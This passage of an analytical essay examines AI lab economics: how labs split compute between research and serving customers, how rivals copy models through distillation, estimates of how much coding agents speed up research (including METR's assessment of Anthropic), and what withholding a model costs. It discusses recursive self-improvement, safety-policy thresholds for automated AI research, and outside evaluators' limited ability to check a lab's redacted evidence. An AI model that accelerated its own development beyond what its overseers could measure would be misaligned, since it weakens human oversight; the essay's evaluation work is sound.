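How labs divide their compute isn't a reliable guide to β. If a lab has chosen the best share, then β = s / (1 − s). OpenAI's 49% in 2025 gives a β of just under 1, and Anthropic's 66% in early 2026 gives about 1.9. But Z.ai's 95% gives an absurd β of 19, which would mean that doubling research makes each serving chip half a million times more valuable. Z.ai had few customers and was spending money to build models that it hoped to sell later, so it wasn't solving this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have been solving it either.

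### What the model leaves out

A lab benefits from this year's research next year, when it will probably have many more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A better model is worth more to a lab that will soon run it on three or four times as many chips, so growth raises the share of compute that goes to research. Amodei also gave Patel an example in which a model cost $1 billion to train last year, and this year brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve. The model has made $2 billion over its life, but the company is spending $10 billion this year to train the next one, so research takes $10 billion of the year's $11 billion of compute, or 91%. The split would be near half at a later stage, when each model costs about as much to train as the one before. Amodei expects that stage to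 come eventually because compute can't keep tripling every year in an economy that grows much more slowly.

Competition also pushes the share up. Patel pointed out that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for perhaps two months and then lose its margins, since it would no longer have the best model. To add this to the model, suppose the value of a serving chip also depends on how much research a lab does relative to a rival of the same size. Multiply V by *s/r*, where *r* is the rival's research share. With β = 1, the best share rises from one half to two thirds, whatever the rival does. If both labs choose two thirds, neither gains an advantage, and each ends up with 11% less than if both had stayed at half. Both would gain from an agreement to give less compute to research, but a lab that went back to half on its own would lose another 16%.

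Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this reasoning. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. But a company has to warn its investors about competition, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what drives Anthropic's research budget.

Amodei agreed that competition would push research budgets up, but he didn't think it would eliminate profits. He compared the industry to a Cournot equilibrium, an economic model in which a few firms each choose how much to produce based on what the others produce, and prices stay above costs. He expects three or perhaps four leading labs, as in cloud computing, because so few companies could raise the money or find the expertise to enter. Patel replied that there were already three leading firms and none was making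 a profit.

The need to order chips early can push research's share of compute either way. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had begun 2026 with about $10 billion of annualised revenue after growing tenfold each year. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. But if he bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. So he buys less than the trend suggests and accepts that he may have to disappoint customers. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was running at about $67 billion a year. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would probably suffer as a result.

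A lab can also order too much compute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warned that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments remain. From early 2027, Anthropic can end its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, but it can't simply cancel most of the others. Surplus chips could go to research at almost no extra cost, which makes ordering too many less risky. Something like this may already have happened in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute, over 70% more than in the second quarter, while revenue grew by only 45%. On Amodei's account, research should have taken a larger share that quarter.

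A lab that is turning customers away has a reason to do less research and serve more of them. If customers are waiting, an extra chip used to serve them might earn nearly as much as the average serving chip. Without a queue, it would earn less, because the lab has already served its best-paying customers. An analyst says in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that a lab short of capacity has to limit usage, make new customers wait or buy more expensive compute elsewhere. According to Axios, the industry as a whole was buying too little compute to meet demand in April 2026, even though the largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

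At $6.84 of revenue per dollar of serving compute, Anthropic could in principle have moved $1 billion of compute from research to serving customers and earned almost $7 billion in revenue. It may not have done so because the people waiting would have brought in much less than the average customer. For example, a subscriber on a fixed monthly price pays no more for using Claude twice as much. Some of the chips may also have been unsuitable for serving, or Anthropic may put a very high value on research. Its published totals are compatible with all three explanations.

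Investors who want profits soon would also push down research's share of compute, since research is the easiest large cost to postpone. In April 2026, Axios cited a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because it spent so heavily on compute, while Anthropic had shown discipline. Amodei has made a selling point of this discipline. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying, "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center." However, Kim reports that OpenAI has been advertising its larger compute supply to investors, so it evidently expects some of them to like heavy spending.

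Anthropic's shareholders will have little power to insist on profits. The company went public as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated mission and the people it affects alongside shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic also doesn't urgently need profits. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, enough to pay for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate, although its bills will rise steeply as new capacity arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier labs' compute.

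In the model, AI agents don't necessarily raise research's share of compute, even though they use research compute themselves. If agents make all research *u* times as productive, the value of serving becomes (1 − s) · (us)^β. This is the old value multiplied by u^β, so the best share stays the same. The agents need chips, but these can come from other research.

Agents do raise the best share if they make additional chips more useful. Without agents, a lab may have more chips than its researchers can find good experiments for. Agents that design and run experiments would remove that limit and raise β. Patel made a stronger version of this argument to Amodei, saying that a lab with a data centre full of machine geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could set the geniuses to work on AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than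 $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

### If rivals can copy the results

The calculation so far assumes that the lab that pays for research keeps the benefit. If a competitor can get the same result a few months later at a fraction of the cost, the leader has less reason to explore and the competitor has a reason to wait. If copying reduced the leader's β from 1 to 0.5, its best research share would fall from a half to a third. Patel also raised the possibility of copying, observing that very few technologies spread as fast as new AI algorithms.

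Others do copy AI labs' advances. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up, gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs produced their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

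Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, is probably the most effective shortcut. When DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, distilled its reasoning model R1 into a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%. Distillation can work with about 4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch roughly guesses that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but not ten times, and admits that the evidence is patchy. Distilled models may also do well on the tests they were built for and worse elsewhere, and the follower still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

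Copying also takes time. A follower that understood the leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. At Anthropic's recent revenue, three months as the only seller of a better model could pay for many experiments. The leader can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models and methods. Followers haven't been able to rely on copying alone. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs.

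Imitation therefore weakens the case for a high research share but doesn't eliminate it. It reduces what the leader earns from each discovery, which is a reason to do less research. But it also means that a lab that stops making discoveries will sooner have nothing special to sell, which is a reason to do more. Anthropic's research share rose between early 2025 and early 2026, and by April 2026 the company had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Fear of copying evidently didn't make Anthropic cut back, though the falling cost of serving customers may have mattered more than either effect of imitation.

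A lab can partly control how much its research benefits rivals. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, and Epoch AI points out that frontier labs could keep their most powerful models to themselves or sell them only to selected customers. That would protect the return on research but reduce the revenue that pays for it. It wouldn't stop researchers from changing employers, or from reconstructing a method once they know it works.

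## How much a coding model speeds up the lab that owns it

A lab that keeps its best coding model to itself gives up revenue. The benefit depends on how much the model speeds up the lab's research. Coding agents can finish some tasks many times faster than a person, but research also includes work that they hardly speed up.

### One project, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new way of filtering training data produces better models, and the project takes 50 working days (all numbers here are invented). She spends 5 days on the idea and on reading what others have tried, then 20 days writing the filter, the changes to the training software and the tests. The experiments take 15 days, most of which she spends waiting for chips to become free and for small models to train. She spends the last 10 days analysing and writing up the results.

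A coding agent helps most with the 20 days of coding. It can also restart a training run that crashes at night and draw the charts afterwards. But if a small model takes three days to train on the available chips, an agent doesn't shorten that. The agent also does little to help her decide whether the filter was worth trying, just as OpenAI's researchers made little use of agents for high-level planning.

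If coding becomes 5 times faster, the 20 days shrink to 4 and the project takes 34 days instead of 50, an uplift of 1.47. In general, if coding takes a share *f* of the time and becomes *g* times faster, the uplift is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/g).

With f = 0.4 and g = 5, the uplift is 1/(0.6 + 0.08) = 1.47. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 30 days would remain, so the uplift cannot exceed 1/0.6 = 1.67. A much better coding agent, one that makes coding 20 times faster instead of 5, therefore only raises the uplift from 1.47 to 1.61.

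Larger gains have to come from the other steps. If the agent also halves the time for analysis, the project takes 29 days, an uplift of 1.72. If it did everything except the experiments instantly, the project would take 15 days, an uplift of 3.3.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because the researcher can start a second project while her models train. She can also change how she works when code takes less time to write, for example by testing ten versions of the filter instead of deciding which two to try. Her output over a year could then grow by more than the speed-up of any single project.

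### Waiting for chips

But if all her colleagues do the same, they will queue for the same chips. Suppose the queue lengthens the experiments from 15 days to 25. The project then takes 44 days even with the faster coding, and the uplift falls from 1.47 to 1.14.

Researchers with agents can make up for some of the missing chips. They can make the training code more efficient, catch a bug before it ruins a run, stop a hopeless experiment early, or design a smaller one to answer the same question. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, neither can replace the other, and higher values mean easier replacement. The table shows what happens if a lab gets ten times as much research labour but no more chips, in a standard model that gives labour and chips equal weight.

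| Elasticity between labour and chips | Research speed with 10 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | none |

Whitfill, whose forum post had questioned whether recursive self-improvement would lock in a lead, estimated this elasticity with Cheryl Wu in 2025, using data on four AI labs. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. When they compared the number of researchers with total research compute, labour seemed to replace chips easily. But labour could hardly replace chips at all once they accounted for the fact that experiments at the frontier get larger as AI models do. Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is disputed.

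Many people who estimate uplift use something near the middle row. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of research is roughly labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If so, researchers with the same chips would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research.

But labs' compute is tripling every year, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks. With Greenblatt's weights, that growth alone makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. Some of this increase only maintains the usual pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find.

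The agents probably use only a small part of these chips. OpenAI says its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day, which is about $150,000 over 250 working days. If OpenAI had 5,000 such researchers, an invented number, they would use $750 million a year. That is 3% of $25 billion, which is half of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. The mean may be well above the median, but a lab is much more likely to run short of chips for experiments than for agents.

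### What the labs count

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This shows how widely Anthropic's staff use agents, but it doesn't measure how much faster they work. Claude could write all of the code without speeding up the work if it wrote at the same pace as the engineers it replaced. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will stop rising even if the agents keep getting better.

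Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers more than code. It gives the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even if that 26% of the work took no time, the bottleneck formula would give an uplift of only 1/0.74 = 1.35. The true uplift could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because people still supervise the work Claude leads.

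OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, so its agents and people together put in about four times as many workdays as the people alone. Research did not necessarily go four times as fast, because a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a researcher's, and a person has to correct some of it.

The number of lines of code merged per contributor comes closer to measuring output. Anthropic reported that this number was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second.

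### From more code to more research

Kwa tried to work out how much more a researcher achieves when code output rises eightfold. His simplest model says that research output is code to the power β times everything else to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI helps only with code, the uplift is

U = 8^β.

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and gets 2.83.

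He then allows for different elasticities, this time between code and other work. If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding and σ is the elasticity, the uplift is

U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

With σ = 0, this becomes the bottleneck formula from the data-filtering project. Extra code is then useful only if the rest of the work can keep up with it, so with β = 0.5, code output could at most double. Anthropic's contributors produced 8 times as much. Either the strict bottleneck doesn't describe their work, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old code.

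Given the eightfold increase, the uplift hardly depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, agents must have made coding 23 times faster, and researchers spend only 17% of their time on it, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If σ is 2, coding is less than 5 times faster, but researchers spend 83% of their time on it, and the uplift is 2.91. The uplift depends much more on β. In Kwa's simplest model, it is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 3.5 if β is 0.6.

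A more serious doubt is that agents may write longer code for the same purpose. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, developers merged between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase is really 4.4-fold. When Kwa combines this with a version of his model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. People may also use agents to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project, or write more code because it has become fun.

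Kwa's own estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. He thinks it could be below 2 only if one or more of these problems were very large and AI gave little help outside coding. Even a 1.3-fold speed-up of the other work would raise his figure of 2.83 to 3.22. He adds that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Asking the researchers directly is easier but less reliable. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools were far weaker than the tools of late 2026, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR couldn't rely on it. More and more developers refused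 to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gained most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Some developers who did take part ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken them.

Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains. In a March 2026 survey, the median answer was a fourfold increase in output. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the most capable internal model reported an average increase of about twelvefold. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains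 don't add up to the same gain for the company.

METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had used the survey to argue that its model could *not* automate research, so self-reports can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them.

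### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast a lab's models improve avoids the problem of relying on what employees say or how much code they write. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether its models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the reason. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data that included training compute, headcount and benchmark scores for unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

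The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choice of analysis method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other labs.

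METR also listed reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those may be faster than on vaguer work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

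METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long. More chips for experiments might account for some of the remaining 20%, since Anthropic's spending on research compute rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

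The duration of the faster pace also answers part of an earlier objection. After Anthropic's scores jumped in early 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might have used an unusually large amount of training compute for one model, which would have brought future progress forward without making research faster. Anthropic has since trained three more models, and METR found that the faster pace continued. Todd's other suggestion, that Anthropic had been lagging on the index and was catching up, is harder to dismiss. It fits both METR's worry about a slow baseline and the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers.

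Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning about AI's share. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who has seen the evidence, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he has a stake in how well his company's products are thought to work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found two weeks later that public models are becoming harder to measure too.

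### The uplift that a doubling requires

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers must be working much more than twice as fast if METR is right. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Models improve partly because labs train them with more compute and partly because researchers find methods that get more from the same compute. Suppose each source used to supply half of the improvement. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still supplies 0.5 of the old pace. To double the overall pace, better methods must supply the other 1.5, three times the 0.5 they supplied before. If better methods used to supply two thirds of the improvement, they must now arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and uses a range of 2 to 3.

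Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and compute keeps growing as before, multiplying labour by some factor speeds up research by the square root of that factor. Researchers would then have to be 4 to 9 times as productive to make research 2 to 3 times as fast. Cotra raises this productivity gain to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further discovery takes more work. She calls the number very uncertain and notes that it roughly agrees with the twelvefold gains in the Slack polls, but the polls are too weak for this agreement to count for much.

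The same calculation can be run forwards from Kwa's estimate. With Greenblatt's weights, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes the search for better methods 1.77 times as fast. If such methods supply half of all progress, the models improve about 1.4 times as fast. That is far below METR's central estimate but within its range.

Part of the difference may be real, since Kwa used code from the spring and METR's data run to October, after Anthropic's staff had begun using stronger internal models. But Kwa's 2.83 covers only the help from code, so a tenfold uplift would mean that AI had become very useful for other work as well. Cotra may also be overestimating how much labour a doubling requires, since a smaller uplift would be enough if labour could replace chips more easily than she assumes. If labour could hardly replace chips, as in the first row of the table on elasticity, better methods could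 never arrive more than twice as fast without faster growth in compute. METR's doubling would then be too high, or something other than AI would explain much of it.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

The numbers for Anthropic range from 1.9 to 12, mostly because they measure different things.

| What increased | How many times | Period | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8 | April–June 2026, against 2021–2024 | Anthropic |
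| A researcher's output, from coding agents alone | about 2.5 | April–June 2026 | Kwa |
| A researcher's output | about 10 | October 2026 | Cotra |
| An employee's own productivity | about 12 | October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in Slack polls |
| Pace of improvement on benchmarks | 1.9 | Since October 2025, against the earlier trend | METR |

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall progress. Kwa's estimate is higher, but he thinks that he and Anthropic were probably estimating different quantities. A company's progress also depends on chips, so a researcher can produce 2.5 times as much while the company's progress falls well short of doubling.

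Anthropic's later statements are closer to METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its progress might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Just below two" and "about two" don't really conflict, but readers of the public report couldn't tell how close Anthropic's estimate was to two. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research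 group says*.

In the documentation for its model Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimated in September that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. For Haiku 5.5, it gave 1.7 times. METR's estimate of 1.9 times is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

A difference in definitions also affects whether Anthropic has passed the threshold at which its safety policy counts AI's effect as "dramatic". Cotra summarises the test as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. METR's baseline is instead the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate than that before AI contributed much, doubling METR's baseline would not be enough to meet the test. Cotra nevertheless thinks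 Anthropic has passed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already passed it, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. It also said that "closing the loop", or using its models to help build their successors, is central to its business. Investors could therefore see this acceleration as a risk or as a reason to invest.

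Even if everyone used the same definitions, people who accept that the index rose twice as fast can still disagree about whether AI was the cause, and most of the evidence that might settle this is redacted. They can also disagree about whether doing better on tasks with clear answers means doing better research. METR learned from its interviews that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

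Whether chips will limit further acceleration is also a factual question. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's researchers had also thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on more compute. After seeing Anthropic's data, they found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. They weren't confident in this, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more information.

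Anthropic told METR that it redacted evidence to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish wrote that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about. If he is right, to get the same speed-up a rival would need to know how Anthropic uses its models as well as have access to them.

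## How withholding a model slows rivals, and what it costs

When a lab keeps its best coding model to itself, its rivals can still use their own models, the lab's older ones and whatever other companies sell. Withholding slows a rival only if the withheld model would have helped it more than the best of these.

### Three months without the leader's model

Suppose a lab starts using a new coding model in its research and sells it to nobody for three months. The model gives the lab an uplift of 1.5, so in those three months it does as much research as it would have done in 4.5 months without AI. A rival with a weaker model has an uplift of 1.2 and does 3.6 months' worth. The leader gains the difference, 0.9 months. In general,

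lead gained = length of the release gap × (leader's uplift − rival's uplift).

If the rival's own model gives it an uplift of 1.45, the leader gains only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 months, or about four and a half days. These uplifts are invented, but 1.5 is plausible. METR's estimates imply that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026.

Uplift here has to mean how much faster the whole lab works, because researchers who each produce more still share the same chips. If we instead used the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported in Slack polls, and a rival had no AI at all, a three-month gap would produce a lead of 33 months, which is far more than anyone claims.

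The 0.9 months are months of research at the old speed, without AI. Once the leader starts selling the model, the rival also works at 1.5 times the old speed and can do that research in 0.6 months. If the gap lasts *G* months and the two uplifts are *u* and *v*, catching up takes

G(u − v)/u = G(1 − v/u).

This is always less than *G*. So a lab that holds a model back for three months and then sells it can't delay a rival's research by more than three months, however good the model is.

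The calculation also assumes that a rival would get the full 1.5 if it could buy the model. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report suggests it would get less, since the company thinks that knowledge of how to use its models is worth protecting. If the rival reached only 1.4 with the model, it would fall 0.3 months behind even with access from the first day, and withholding would account for only 0.6 of the 0.9 months.

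A lab could also withhold every new model, which could matter even if withholding a single model may not matter much. If the lab finishes a better model every three months and releases each one only when the next is ready, its researchers are always one model ahead of everyone else's. If each new model adds 0.3 to the uplift, the lab gains 0.9 months of research every quarter, or 3.6 months a year.

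### Why the same gap could matter more later

The forum post *Model access for third parties* argues that a fixed delay matters more as AI progress speeds up. If this month's model is only slightly better than the one from three months ago, it hardly matters which one a researcher uses. According to the post, this was true until the dispute over Mythos in 2026. But if uplift grows by a larger percentage each quarter, the newest model's lead over the previous one keeps growing.

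The post illustrates this with forecasts of software research uplift. The forecasts come from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the last column below applies the catch-up formula to them.

| Date | Uplift from the newest model | Uplift from a model 3 months older | Time to catch up after a 3-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | about 2 | 0.9 months |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 2.7 months |
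| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 2.9 months |

The delay levels off near three months, but the amount of research done in that time keeps growing. By May 2029, the rival would be missing research that would have taken about 400 years without AI. A figure that large is a good reason to treat the later rows only as an illustration of the argument.

The table probably exaggerates the gap for outside safety researchers, according to the post, because their work differs from software research. That reason doesn't apply to a rival lab, which does software research. But a rival lab also has its own models, which is partly why the post's analysis leaves such labs out.

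Another calculation from the same forecasting group gives smaller and more believable numbers. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of making a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in its research, starting in January 2027. The median delay to full automation of AI research was about two months, and the delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work was 3.5 to 5 months. With a 14-day wait, the delays were about two and four weeks, respectively. The delays to the second milestone are longer than the wait itself, presumably because slower research also postpones the next model. A rival that uses the leader's models late should lose less, since it doesn't depend on them alone. Lifland warns that both estimates are very uncertain.

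All of this depends on AI research speeding itself up strongly, which may not happen. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, uplift will grow slowly, and a three-month gap will remain worth days or weeks. One of his arguments, listed in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened that argument, but they don't refute his argument that each further step in AI takes more research than the last. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also cites, reached the same conclusion.

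### Nobody can copy a model that isn't on sale

Withholding a model also prevents distillation, since rivals can't train on its answers if they can't query it. This directly affects the quality of rivals' own models, whether or not their research slows.

The best estimates of this effect concern Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead, but the measured lead is about seven months. The Institute for Progress attributes 6.5 months of catching up to distillation, based partly on experiments in which DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model. ChinaTalk admits that such evidence is scarce.

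A longer release gap should delay a lab that relies on copying almost month for month, because the lab has to wait for each new American model to come out before copying it. An independent rival would lose 0.9 months of research to a three-month gap, while a copier could lose about three months. In a similar example from ChinaTalk, American labs hold their models for an extra six months and Chinese labs lose about six months of fresh material. The most a lab could lose this way is the time that copying had saved it, which is 6.5 months if the think tank is right.

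Distillation also affects how much lead a lab gains by withholding a model, because coding seems to be what Chinese labs have copied most. MiniMax's campaign, the largest that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, focused on coding agents. Alibaba's much larger campaign, with 151 million exchanges, targeted software engineering and long tasks. A lab that copies a good coding agent can use the copy in its own research. If the leader withholds the original, rivals get less help from AI in their research for longer.

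A less expensive defence is to sell the model but hide its reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. If such defences held up, a lab could sell its model and lose little to copying.

Safeguards against copying probably work worst for coding models. A coding agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so the customer sees every action even if the reasoning is hidden. A rival can then run the code to check that it works, and train on whatever passes. ChinaTalk also describes Chinese resellers who offer grey-market access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of whom sell their users' prompts and outputs as training data. Refusing to sell a coding model to anyone is still the surest way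 to stop people from copying it.

### What rivals can use instead

The most obvious limit on withholding a coding model is that the other leading labs also build coding agents. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, 2026, and that Google claims the last one, Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. A high rank doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. In *AI #197*, from early December, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but said he still used Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work, because Astra had become less useful in many ways.

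It isn't clear which lab gets the most from its own models. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, expected Anthropic's best internal models to speed up engineering more than OpenAI's do. A reader replied that OpenAI's public models were better at difficult engineering and mathematics, and so probably more useful for research, while Claude was better at working for long stretches. If people who follow the labs closely disagree about who is ahead, the difference in how much the labs benefit is probably small, but it could be large, since neither person could compare the labs' unreleased models directly.

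The lead also changes hands often. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described how OpenAI looked unstoppable until late 2025, then Google overtook it, Anthropic led by spring 2026, and OpenAI soon responded with GPT-5.5. Amodei has written that the American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Such close competition shortens the useful part of a release gap. If a rival finishes an equally good model one month into a three-month gap, the leader gains 0.3 months of research instead of 0.9, and gives up sales for the other two months without any benefit.

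A lab that leads may fall behind within months. If it has withheld its model, it can expect its rivals to withhold theirs once they lead. If two labs took turns leading and withheld equally good models for equally long, neither would gain an advantage over the other, and both would lose customers.

Open-weight models limit how long withholding can work, since no lab can take them off the market. Many of the best are Chinese. ChinaTalk thinks the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is really about nine months, because American labs keep finished models to themselves before release. A rival can always use a model about as good as the leader's from seven to nine months ago. This doesn't help rivals much if a lab withholds a model for three months, but if it withheld one for a year, they could get something similar for free before the year was over. Withholding might delay the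 open-weight equivalent a little, because the makers of open-weight models also learn from what American labs release.

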